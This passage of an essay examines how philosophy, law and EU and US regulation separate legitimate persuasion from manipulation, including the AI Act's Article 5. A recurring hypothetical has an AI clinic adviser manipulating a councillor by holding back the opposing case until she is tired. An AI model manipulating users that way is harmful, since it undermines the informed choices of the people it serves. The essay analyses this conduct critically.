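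The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes how Stevenson classified the ways words can change attitudes. "Reason" covers any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. "Persuasion" covers the other ways, through emotive terms, metaphor, tone of voice or rhythm. Martin Luther King's repetition of "I have a dream" is persuasion in this sense. The patients' records would be reasons, while the story of the woman who died would be partly a reason and partly persuasion, depending on how the adviser told it.

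In a 1937 essay, reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963), Stevenson describes two people arguing about public payments to the poor. Both know every consequence, but one is sympathetic by temperament and the other is cold, so no rational method can settle their dispute. There is still what Stevenson calls a "way", because the sympathetic one can describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other begins to care. Stevenson saw no reason to scorn this non-rational persuasion, since he believed that our personalities grow only through such contact with others.

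Stevenson objected to persuasion that passes for logic. His best-known example is the persuasive definition, which gives a word a new meaning while keeping its emotional force. Someone who says that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity, and has little to do with wide reading, is shifting people's admiration from reading to sensitivity. "Manipulation" is a word of blame, so a philosopher who defines it may also be changing what people blame. That may be one reason the definitions conflict so persistently.

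### MacIntyre's charge

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that emotivism, the view that moral talk only expresses preferences and tries to change other people's, removes the distinction between an exploit and honest moral persuasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* quotes his claim that emotivism entails "the obliteration of any genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative social ...". He contrasted it with Kant's ethics, in which treating people as ends means offering them what one takes to be good reasons and leaving them to judge. If emotivism is true, he argued, everyone is a means to everyone else's aims. He thought it was false, because he believed people can work out rationally what the best life is, but he also thought modern people live as if it were true.

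Stevenson distinguishes "reason" from "persuasion", but he draws the line in a different place than MacIntyre wanted. Stevenson's colleague Richard Brandt imagined a man who turns against socialised medicine because approving of it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. The threat of expulsion is a fact that changes the man's attitude, so it counts as "reason", while King's speech counts partly as "persuasion". Stevenson replied that most people would call the club irrelevant, meaning that it ought not to influence the man's judgment. Calling it irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, and Stevenson was only trying to describe how people make such judgments.

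An emotivist can therefore condemn manipulation. The condemnation expresses an attitude towards a way of changing minds and has whatever backing other moral judgments have. MacIntyre would presumably reply that this is how the genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative persuasion disappears. That charge seems too strong for the council, though. Councillors who disagree about w may all disapprove of wearing a colleague down until she can't follow the other side, and they can apply that standard together without first agreeing on what a moral judgment is. The charge has more force where their attitudes to the method also differ, as they probably do over the story of the death, because on Stevenson's account each side can then only try to change the other's attitude.

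### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, there may be a correct value of w, or a range of reasonable ones, in which case the missing label y exists. Stevenson imagined an opponent who wants a special truth to guide his interests and complains that mere influence is no substitute. Stevenson answered that he didn't understand what this truth was supposed to be about.

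Even if the realist is right, nobody on the council can look up the correct label, and both sides will claim it. The label also doesn't identify exploits. If a sect drugged slave owners until they freed everyone they had enslaved, a realist would say that the owners reached a moral truth, but also that nobody reasoned with them. The realist can only establish the second point by examining how the owners' minds were changed. For factual beliefs, one can ask whether the influence would have pushed people the other way if the facts had been different. But many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been different, and if they are right, this test can't be applied to those truths.

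Anti-realists have to rely on the process from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson suggested in 1968 that people who admit they may be morally mistaken expect that there are reasons they haven't yet considered that ought to change their attitudes. Simon Blackburn later proposed, similarly, that worrying about being wrong means worrying that some improvement in one's outlook would lead one to give up the view. This supplies a reference standard that doesn't require moral facts and is closely related to reflective endorsement.

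In 2007, Andy Egan found a difficulty with Blackburn's account. Suppose someone holds a conviction so firmly that nothing she would count as an improvement could remove it. On Blackburn's account, she can't coherently suspect that it is mistaken, although she can suspect this of other people's equally firm convictions. An exploit that changed what the councillor counts as an improvement would put her in this position, and she would have no doubts to prompt her to check.

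### Values that the earlier self cannot judge

Some changes of value are beyond the earlier self's judgment even when nobody has interfered. L. A. Paul discusses them in *Transformative Experience* (2014). One of her examples is a chance to become a vampire. A person's friends have all done it, they say it is wonderful, and they add that she can't understand it until she is one herself. The usual way to make a decision is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and compare the totals. She can't do that, because she doesn't know what being a vampire is like and because the experience will change what she values. Write u₀ for her values now and u₁ for her values afterwards. It may be that

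u₀(stay) > u₀(change) and u₁(change) > u₁(stay),

so that each self approves of being the self it is.

The friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter, because their values have already changed. The same is true of any conversion. If everyone the clinic adviser persuaded were glad of it, the adviser might have improved their moral understanding or merely replaced their standards. Paul suggests that people can still rationally choose such an experience if they do so to discover who they would become. That seems right for prospective parents, who know they face this kind of choice. But a councillor who asks for advice about two clinics doesn't know that her values might change, so she hasn't chosen to discover who she would become.

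Paul's examples mostly involve one leap, whereas Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work gradually towards a value they don't yet have. A student might take a course in classical music because she suspects she is missing something, though she can't fully say what is good about the music. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", and in an earlier article described them as resting on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". The student knows that her present reason is inadequate and expects to replace it with a better one. She can't yet assess the values she will come to hold, but she can recognise her own shortcomings and work to overcome them. Callard argues that this makes the change rational, even though no argument from her old values would have been enough.

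MacIntyre's example of a child who learns chess is harder, because the child doesn't aspire to anything. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, an adult offers the child candy for playing and more candy for winning. At first the child has every reason to cheat. Later the child may come to enjoy the skills that chess demands, and cheating would then defeat the point of playing. The adult has used a bribe to change what the child values, yet few people would call it an exploit. One explanation is that the candy stops mattering, since the child could quit when it runs out but keeps playing for something the game itself provides. But a value isn't better just because it outlasts the pressure that produced it, so its persistence is at most a useful sign that the change wasn't an exploit.

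### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, turned these ideas into a proposed standard in 2023. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement matters because a system that froze everyone's values would block every future moral reform. Ammann borrows "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns how an institution came to hold power and how it exercises it. Similarly, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, whatever the new values are.

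Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert with a friend who loves jazz, but he suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps suggesting, and becomes obsessed. We can see that something went wrong in Elsa's case without a theory of whether jazz is worth loving. Ammann proposes that the difference lies in how far people direct the change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening. Daniel could have stopped at any time, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to stop, even if she chose to attend the first meeting. Finley falls somewhere between them, and Ammann suggests that legitimacy may come in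 degrees. She offers the account as a starting point and says that it needs testing against cases such as parenting and education.

The comments on her post included some tests. One reader disliked the cult example, claiming without evidence that keeping 1% of recruits is a good result for a cult. The reader also pointed out that people absorb the values of every new social group they join, which we routinely accept. The same reader tried a physical criterion, on which a change is illegitimate if something rearranges the brain directly, as an iron bar through the skull or heroin does. Antidepressants are an exception. Requiring that the person take the drug voluntarily doesn't fix the criterion, because a patient may not know about a rare side effect. The last example was a pill that pays $1 million and makes its taker 1% more like a murderer. Someone might take it knowingly. Every step would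 be voluntary and the person could stop at any point, but each pill would make the next more tempting. This case seems the most damaging, because the ability to change course protects people only while they still want to use it.

Another reader argued that a change can be acceptable without meeting Ammann's standard, and compared it to crossing a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway would be dangerous. The reader asked why being unable to turn back midway should matter if a person endorses the change now and would still endorse it with full knowledge. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument, but she doubted that each person has a single idealised self to consult, or that anyone could find out what it would accept. She also conceded that her standard forbids some good changes, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. She accepts this because she fears that the alternatives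 are worse.

Ammann's standard does not depend on the judge's final opinion, as reflective endorsement does, so a thorough exploit can't pass by leaving its victim content. It also permits moral argument, which an outright ban on changing people's final goals would not. But it depends on the value that people should direct their own lives, which a strict religious community or a devoted party member might reject. As with Stevenson's reply to Brandt, the standard works among people who already share the attitude behind it.

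### Conversations on the doorstep

Field experiments show that a short conversation can change moral and political attitudes for months. The most closely tested method is deep canvassing, in which campaigners visit voters at home, ask about their views without criticising them, and exchange personal stories. The first famous result, a 2014 study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green in *Science*, was fraudulent, and the journal retracted it after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found irregularities in LaCour's data.

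Broockman and Kalla then ran a real trial in South Florida, published in 2016. They first recruited voters to what looked like an unrelated series of opinion surveys. They then randomly assigned each voter to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling, and 56 canvassers talked to 501 voters. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to recall being judged for being different and to consider whether transgender people have similar experiences. Afterwards, these voters rated their feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer on a 0-to-100 scale than the recycling group did. The change lasted at least three months and exceeded the average fall in hostility towards gay people in the United States between 1998 and 2012. The conversations also raised support for a law against discrimination, even after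 voters had seen the arguments against it.

Kalla and Broockman's three later trials, published in 2020, involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only gave arguments had no detectable effect. Canvassers who gave the same arguments and also exchanged stories changed attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of public opinion to about the 53rd, a small shift and much less striking than the result from Florida.

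These results fit Stevenson's account of the two people arguing about the poor, in which arguments fail and a moving description succeeds. But the successful conversations also included the arguments, so the experiment can't show whether the stories persuaded people by themselves or made them willing to listen. It also doesn't show whether the stories gave voters a reason to change their minds. A voter who remembers being despised may learn what exclusion is like for someone else, which is relevant to a law against it, or may just come to like a friendly visitor.

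Deep canvassing does fairly well by Ammann's standard, since the voter does much of the talking and can close the door. It does worse under the definition based on selection, because campaigners developed the method by keeping what changed people's minds. Its effects survived opposing arguments, which counts in its favour, though watching the other side's case is a weaker test than hearing an able critic reply in person. None of these trials included the most useful comparison, in which canvassers would argue for exclusion by exchanging stories about, say, a job lost to an immigrant. If that worked as well, with voters just as free to close the door, the method's success would not be evidence of which attitude was better.

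### Abolition

The campaign against slavery is the hardest historical case for any standard based on reflection, because so many thoughtful people had considered slavery and accepted it. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and learned theologians later used scripture to defend slavery. In 1791, the British House of Commons debated William Wilberforce's motion to end the slave trade and rejected it by 163 votes to 88. If a member had been moved by Wilberforce's speech, thought it over for a month among respected colleagues and then changed back, the speech would have met the reflection criterion for an exploit.

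Part of the dispute concerned facts. Defenders of the slave trade said that it trained sailors for the navy. Thomas Clarkson collected ships' muster rolls and showed that the trade killed sailors in great numbers. The rolls could not settle how much an African's suffering should count against a planter's profits, and on that question the abolitionists used what Stevenson would call persuasion as well as reasons. They distributed a printed plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, with more than 400 people lying side by side, to horrify people as well as inform them. The Commons heard both reasons and persuasion for nearly twenty years before it voted to abolish the trade in 1807, by 283 to 16.

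John Newton's life shows that a conversion may leave important moral views unchanged. He became a devout Christian in 1748, then captained slave ships until 1754, and later wrote that he had felt no scruple about the trade at the time. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning it and confessing his part. The younger and older Newton each approved of his own values, as in Paul's pair of inequalities. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Charles Taylor proposes choosing between such selves by judging the step from one view to the other, rather than ranking the two views from a neutral standpoint. A step is a gain if it corrects a confusion or takes in something the earlier view had shut out, and the step back would not. The older Newton could explain his earlier lack of scruple by custom and self-interest, which the younger Newton would have recognised as poor grounds for a moral opinion. The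 younger Newton had no comparable explanation for the older one's horror.

This is a persuasive account of Newton, but converts to bad causes can tell similar stories. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers came to believe that governments should sterilise people they considered unfit, and about thirty American states passed laws for it. These reformers also thought they had outgrown custom and sentiment. Like the people who accepted slavery after reflection, they had seldom listened to those affected, and this omission can be identified without knowing how either case ended. Readers of Olaudah Equiano's 1789 autobiography could learn what slavery was like from a man who had been enslaved. It seems reasonable for any reflection procedure to require hearing from the people a decision would affect, and this requirement would have counted against both groups.

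The requirement doesn't decide how the councillor should weigh a life against visits from a nurse, because people who need surgery and people who depend on the nurse would both be affected. It does help describe what an adviser may do. Suppose the adviser tells her openly that it hopes to change her priorities. Over several weeks, while she is rested, it introduces her to patients of both kinds, and she can end the meetings whenever she likes. At the end she treats a life as worth 3,000 visits instead of 1,000. A colleague who called this an exploit would struggle to name anything wrong with it except the number. In the case where the adviser waited until she was tired, the colleague could object to the timing, and so could someone who thought 3,000 was exactly right.

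## How laws and written rules define manipulation

A colleague can object to the adviser's timing whatever she thinks of the hospital, and English judges have heard complaints of this kind for more than two centuries. In 1807, Lord Eldon said that a court should look at "how the intention was produced". Legislators have since written rules on the same pattern for shops, websites and AI systems. Many of these rules can prohibit a message that is entirely true, so they are a promising place to look for a definition that doesn't rely on ground truth.

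### Undue influence in English law

In the early 1870s, Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood whose rules required her to give up her property, obey the lady superior, Miss Skinner, and take no outside advice without permission. She gave the sisterhood about £7,000, left in 1879 and later sued for what remained. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal found no evidence that Miss Skinner had pressed her for money or kept any of it for herself. But the judges held that Miss Allcard could have recovered the gifts, because she had made them under an influence she could hardly resist and without independent advice. She lost only because she had waited too long to sue. The judges didn't have to decide whether the sisterhood's religious teaching was true, or whether its work among the poor deserved the money.

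The leading modern judgment on undue influence is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals involving wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls said that influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought a more precise test impossible, because relationships and ways of abusing them vary too much. He said a claimant will normally succeed if she proves that she trusted the other person with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation, unless the other person provides a satisfactory one. In an 1881 case, an impoverished father had persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future property for his mortgage debts. The children won, although nobody could prove that he had pressed them,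 because he had power over them and never came to court to explain himself.

Judges would have to suspect every Christmas present if the law did not require that a gift call for an explanation. Suppose that one relationship of trust in 20 involves abuse, and that someone gives away most of her property in 40% of the abusive relationships and 1% of the others. By Bayes's theorem, such a gift raises the probability of abuse from 5% to about 68%. A Christmas present barely changes the probability because it is about as common in both kinds of relationship. These figures are invented, but they show how a court can treat an unusual gift as evidence of how the giver was persuaded without calling the gift wrong.

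A claimant alleging undue influence doesn't have to show that the transaction was bad for her. According to *Undue Influence* (2002), an article in a Singapore law journal, the English Court of Appeal held soon after *Etridge* that she also doesn't have to show she would have refused without the influence. The test can therefore identify flattery that we would miss if we compared her decision with a true label or with what she would decide on reflection.

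The other person can cite independent advice as evidence that the claimant decided freely, but this isn't conclusive. Lord Nicholls noted that someone may fully understand what she is doing and still act under another's influence. The independent adviser doesn't have to agree with her decision, because competent advice is not the same as approval, according to an Estates Gazette article citing a 1911 judgment. Talking to someone with no stake in the vote would therefore give the councillor some protection even if that person disagreed with her.

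Soon after the judgment, *First thoughts on RBS v Etridge* (Smith, 2001) discussed an objection to Lord Nicholls's wording. If a suspicious transaction is one that nobody would enter without undue influence, a claimant must prove undue influence before she can show that her transaction was suspicious. Judges can avoid this circularity by asking whether the transaction can be explained by what Lord Justice Lindley, in Miss Allcard's case, called the "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act". But that test makes acts of unusual moral conviction look suspicious. Someone who concluded that strangers' lives matter as much as her family's, and so gave nearly everything to a trusted mentor's charity, would look like a victim until the mentor proved otherwise.

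### True information that misleads

Consumer law in the European Union considers a practice's effect on a typical consumer rather than on the particular claimant. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024), a law firm's note, summarises the test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A misleading or aggressive practice is unfair if it causes the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, to make a decision about a transaction that she would not otherwise have made. The directive calls this effect "material distortion", which means appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so changing the decision. It also covers "undue influence", but only in the narrower sense of exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer.

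Whether a statement breaches the directive doesn't depend only on whether it is true. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) cites a 2013 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that false information is unlawful only if it is also likely to change a decision. It cites another in which the court accepted that a trader can mislead people with correct information by overemphasizing part of it. In that case, a Danish satellite broadcaster had advertised its monthly charge much more prominently than a further charge payable every six months. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader will lose a job or livelihood unless they buy, even when that is true.

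The broadcaster's case still depends on a fact, the total price. Both charges were correct, but a viewer who noticed only the larger print would have a false belief about the total, and a court could check that belief against the bill. The rule against traders pleading that their livelihood depends on a sale requires no such check, because it treats the plea as the wrong sort of reason for buying anything. Legislators could ban the plea because hardly anyone thinks a salesman's hardship should decide which vacuum cleaner to buy. They would have trouble writing a similar list of banned appeals for politics, where people often argue about hardship to one group or another.

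### A bank that sold loans with insurance

In experiments on framing, people choose differently depending on how an offer is worded or arranged. The law's "average consumer" sounds too sensible to do that, and in the Compass Banca case an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the concept should allow for such lapses. The bank offered personal loan customers optional insurance, which covered some risks unrelated to the loan, and had those who took it sign both contracts on the same occasion. Italy's competition authority argued that this presentation made the loan and the insurance look like a single offer, and it wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank proposed other changes, but the authority found them inadequate and fined it €4.7 million in 2019.

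The Court of Justice ruled in November 2024 that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, but that the risk of a bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. As Hinrichs and De Hert explain, a national court must find it "duly established" that the practice distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the ruling, adds that offering two products together isn't in itself aggressive, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. Once an authority finds a practice unfair, it may require a cooling-off period if no equally effective measure would restrict the business less.

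A cooling-off period is a short reflection procedure with legal force. If J(x) is the customer's decision at the bank and R(p, x) is her decision after seven days, the authority can ask whether the two differ without judging whether the insurance is worth buying. Using the fall in sales to measure the difference would overstate it, since some customers who wanted the policy would forget to come back. The method is also better suited to detecting false beliefs than changes in values. A belief that the insurance is compulsory probably won't survive a week and a second look at the contract, but a change in what someone values might last much longer, whatever caused it.

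Hinrichs and De Hert think the court has set a high threshold, and they expect national courts to apply it differently. They suggest that a planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, might provide clearer guidance. In its work programme, the European Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Until the EU adopts a new law, regulators have to rely on the 2005 directive.

### Websites that steer people

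Several newer rules deal with "dark patterns", which are interface designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Under California's privacy law, a dark pattern is an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", and agreement obtained through one does not count as consent.

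Neither law defines a free decision, but California's regulations make the idea easier to apply by requiring symmetry. If a visitor can agree to the sale of her data with one click, she must be able to refuse just as easily. An inspector can count the clicks without knowing what she ought to choose. The council could similarly ask the adviser to divide the hour equally between the plans and present each when the councillor is equally alert. That would deal with tiredness, but symmetry would be a poor rule for the content of an argument. An adviser that gave equal time to the cases for and against hand-washing in maternity wards would mislead people about the strength of the evidence.

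The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has two main tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The unfairness test doesn't require anyone to have a false belief, so the FTC can apply it to a website where every sentence is true.

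In 2023, the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and deliberately made the subscription hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC relied partly on a 2010 law that requires online sellers of subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, and the button can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". That label made people phrase a refusal as giving up something they wanted, without misdescribing Prime's terms.

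Investigators in such a case can count things like pages, clicks and the fees of people who never meant to subscribe. They can also assume that someone who tries to cancel wants to cancel. A councillor's first opinion of a hospital doesn't provide a similar standard, because an adviser may legitimately try to change it.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act combines several of these tests. Let t be a technique that an AI system uses, D(t) the decision that a person then makes, and D(0) the decision she would have made without it. The article prohibits selling or using the system if t is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and if, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, it produces the result

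D(t) ≠ D(0).

The change must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or others. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret it, titled *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*.

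According to the guidelines, manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn it from its training data or because human raters reward it during training. The prohibition doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. A technique can be manipulative even when people are aware of its influence, as long as they can't resist it, so the Commission doesn't share some philosophers' view that manipulation must be hidden.

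According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. Taken literally, that last requirement would make informed decisions rare among people who use chatbots. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) had proposed a similar four-part definition that included the absence of manipulation. Including it makes the reasoning circular, because the Act identifies a prohibited technique partly by whether it impairs informed decisions.

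The Commission draws on consumer law to define a changed decision. A regulator needs to show only that the technique is likely to change what people decide. A technique that uses accurate information can meet this test if the presentation distorts the decision. The regulator usually considers the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets, but may consider the effect on a particular person if the system tailors its messages to each user.

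Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe and reversible the effects are, how many people they reach and how vulnerable those people are. Bruises or temporary discomfort are not enough, so a system that manipulates people with only minor consequences does not break this rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that profiling people for political messages could affect them significantly without causing significant harm.

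Article 5(1)(b) is defined by the target rather than the technique. It prohibits systems from exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm. The guidelines' examples, as reported by the Future of Privacy Forum, include a therapy chatbot that exploits users' cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products, and a program that targets people in poor postcodes with ads for predatory loans. Article 5(1)(b) does not list tiredness, so the clinic adviser's timing could break only Article 5(1)(a).

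Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft covered distortions of behaviour but not of preferences. A system could change what someone wants today and affect what she does only much later. The final text still refers to behaviour, although the Commission's guidelines also mention the formation of opinions and beliefs. An adviser could therefore give the councillor new priorities without clearly breaching the law until she acted on them.

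National regulators can impose fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Because the penalties are so high, the Commission recommends interpreting the prohibitions narrowly. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the 2025 guidelines don't cover the new prohibitions that will apply from 2 December 2026.

### Persuasion that remains legal

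The guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion". DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) quotes a passage in which a lawful persuader may appeal to emotion as well as reason but "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". An adviser could therefore tell the story of the woman who died, as long as it was open about wanting a vote for the hospital.

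The AI Act has a separate rule for systems intended to influence elections or referendums. It classes them as high-risk, so providers must assess the risks before putting them on the market. The rule is due to apply from December 2027, and European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) analyses the Commission's draft guidelines on it. The draft covers a chatbot that political actors use to win voters' support for a candidate or policy, whether or not it succeeds. It excludes a general-purpose chatbot that clearly declines to give voting advice. Because the rule depends on the system's purpose, a regulator can apply it without separating manipulation from good arguments. The rule would cover the clinic adviser only if the district held a referendum on the hospital, since a vote among councillors is neither an election nor a referendum.

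China's rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional contact took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have banned these services from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. To apply that ban, an official would have to judge whether the user's decision was unreasonable, with no ground-truth label to check against, as well as how the service produced it.

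### A typical person, another decision, and harm

The rules differ in what a claimant or regulator has to prove about the effect of an influence.

| Rule | Whose decision matters | Must the decision change? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English undue influence | The claimant's | No | No |
| EU consumer directive | The average consumer's | A likely change is enough | No |
| Digital Services Act | Platform users' | Impairment is enough | No |
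| California's privacy law | The user's | Impairment is enough | No |
| FTC unfairness test | Consumers' | No | Yes, or likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | An average group member's or one person's | A likely change is enough | Yes, or likely |

A typical person is a reasonable standard for knowledge and attention. A court can estimate what most borrowers know about insurance and how closely they read a contract. But it can't determine how many home visits a life is worth in the same way. The average resident in a survey might say 1,000, which would make an answer of 3,000 unusual but wouldn't prove that an exploit produced it. A court that treated departures from the average as distortions would count most moral reforms as distortions in their early years.

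Asking whether someone would have decided otherwise raises a different problem, because every successful argument changes someone's decision. The EU's rules therefore also require impaired judgment. This works when both sides agree on what good judgment needs, such as knowing the total price. But councillors may disagree about whether the story of the woman who died impaired their colleague's judgment or improved it.

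Harm is easiest to establish when somebody loses money or health and gets nothing in return. Most public policies help some people at others' expense, so asking whether a policy is harmful on balance is usually the same as asking whether to adopt it.

### Rules that AI companies write

Some AI companies publish rules on how their models may influence users. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis. It allows persuasive political writing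 for a general audience, but not content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or groups.

The disclosure test has a precedent in public policy. In 2008, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrowed John Rawls's "publicity principle", under which a government shouldn't steer people in ways it wouldn't be willing to defend to them openly. A strict version for an AI adviser would require that J(x) = J(x, s), meaning that the judge's verdict stays the same once she knows how the adviser selected its argument. Anthropic's version is easier to use during a conversation because it concerns the model's willingness to disclose, which the model can assess without predicting how the user would react.

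This test distinguishes two things the adviser did in the same hour. The adviser could hardly tell the councillor that it was delaying discussion of the clinics until she was too tired to follow, because she would ask to stop and continue the next day. But it could tell her that it was describing one woman's death because death rates don't convey what a family loses. The timing therefore fails the test and the story passes, and nobody has to decide how much fear is justified.

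The main weakness of a disclosure test is that an influencer can be willing to disclose a bad method. A preacher who terrifies children with hell would gladly explain why he does it, and an AI system that had learned to regard flattery as kindness would be just as open. People can also resent an honest attempt to change their minds, so the user's likely annoyance is a poor substitute for the model's own judgment. Disclosure also does not always remove a method's effect. The European Commission accepts that some deceptive techniques may continue to distort behaviour even after a notice tells people they are dealing with a chatbot or a faked recording.

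### The councillor's hour under Article 5(1)(a)

Suppose the district is in the EU, a company sells the clinic adviser to councils, and a resident complains to the regulator. If the adviser persuaded the councillor by showing her accurate and representative patient records, it used no prohibited technique, so the complaint fails at once.

If the adviser waited until she was tired, the regulator can continue. Exhaustion is a situation that makes people easier to influence, and transcripts of the adviser's conversations with other councillors would show whether it regularly left the opposing case until late. The timing also impaired her ability to make an informed decision, since she couldn't take in the benefits of one of the two options. The regulator could check whether the timing was likely to change her vote by running the test in which residents read the transcript in different orders.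 A large gap between the groups would be good evidence that it was. Supporters of both plans could accept each step of this reasoning.

They would differ on harm. The article requires harm to a person or group and doesn't mention weighing harms against each other. On a literal reading, losing the nurse could be significant harm to the villagers who depend on her. But if the adviser had used the same trick to win a vote for the clinics, the deaths the hospital would have prevented would also be significant harm. Almost any manipulated vote on a serious subject would then meet the condition. If the regulator instead weighed the lives the hospital would save against the nurse's visits, it would have to decide which plan was better before it could say whether the adviser had broken the law.

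Legislators could avoid this by removing the harm condition, as English judges do when they set aside a gift that did the giver no harm. But those judges only undo private transactions, usually at the request of someone who regrets one. If a regulator could fine people for political persuasion without proving harm, any government might want to use that power against its critics.

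## How accusations of manipulation are used against disagreement

People can use a charge of manipulation to dismiss an argument even when they have no legal power to punish anyone. A councillor who favours the clinics might say that the adviser exploited his colleague's judgment, and then never look at the patients' records that the adviser showed her. If he is right, he has explained why she changed her mind, but he hasn't shown that the hospital is a bad plan.

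She will find it hard to answer her colleague, because someone whose judgment an adviser has exploited may also be sure that it didn't happen. Suppose that 95% of people an adviser has exploited would deny being exploited, as would 98% of people it has persuaded honestly. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, so her denial should hardly change anyone's mind. Her colleague can fairly say that it doesn't clear the adviser, but not that it proves how thoroughly the adviser manipulated her.

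### Seeing bias in other people

Psychologists have found that people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight well-known biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students may have reason to think they are unusual, so 30 others compared themselves with their classmates. They still rated themselves less susceptible, but by a smaller margin (5.05 against 5.85). These students did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to be less nervous about public speaking, weaknesses that people can hardly miss in themselves.

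In a second experiment, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness. They then read that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves this way, and only 19 of the 79 (24%) admitted that their ratings had been too generous. Some of the 79 really were better than average, so not all of them had a mistake to admit. If the group was typical of Stanford, about 46 of the 91 were above the median, so at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves. Even if all 19 who admitted it were among those 33, another 14 had shown the bias, read a description of it and denied it.

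The last experiment is the closest to an accusation. Pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one of them, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid. Because the scores were random, the researchers could attribute this difference to them without judging the test. Students with high scores said that their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion much more than their own score had influenced theirs (5.00 against 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 7). Students with low scores saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partner. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people who do well on a test readily attribute complaints about it to the other person's low score.

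Given these findings, the suspicious councillor is likely to overlook whatever made him suspicious, and his colleague is likely to overlook what the adviser did to her.

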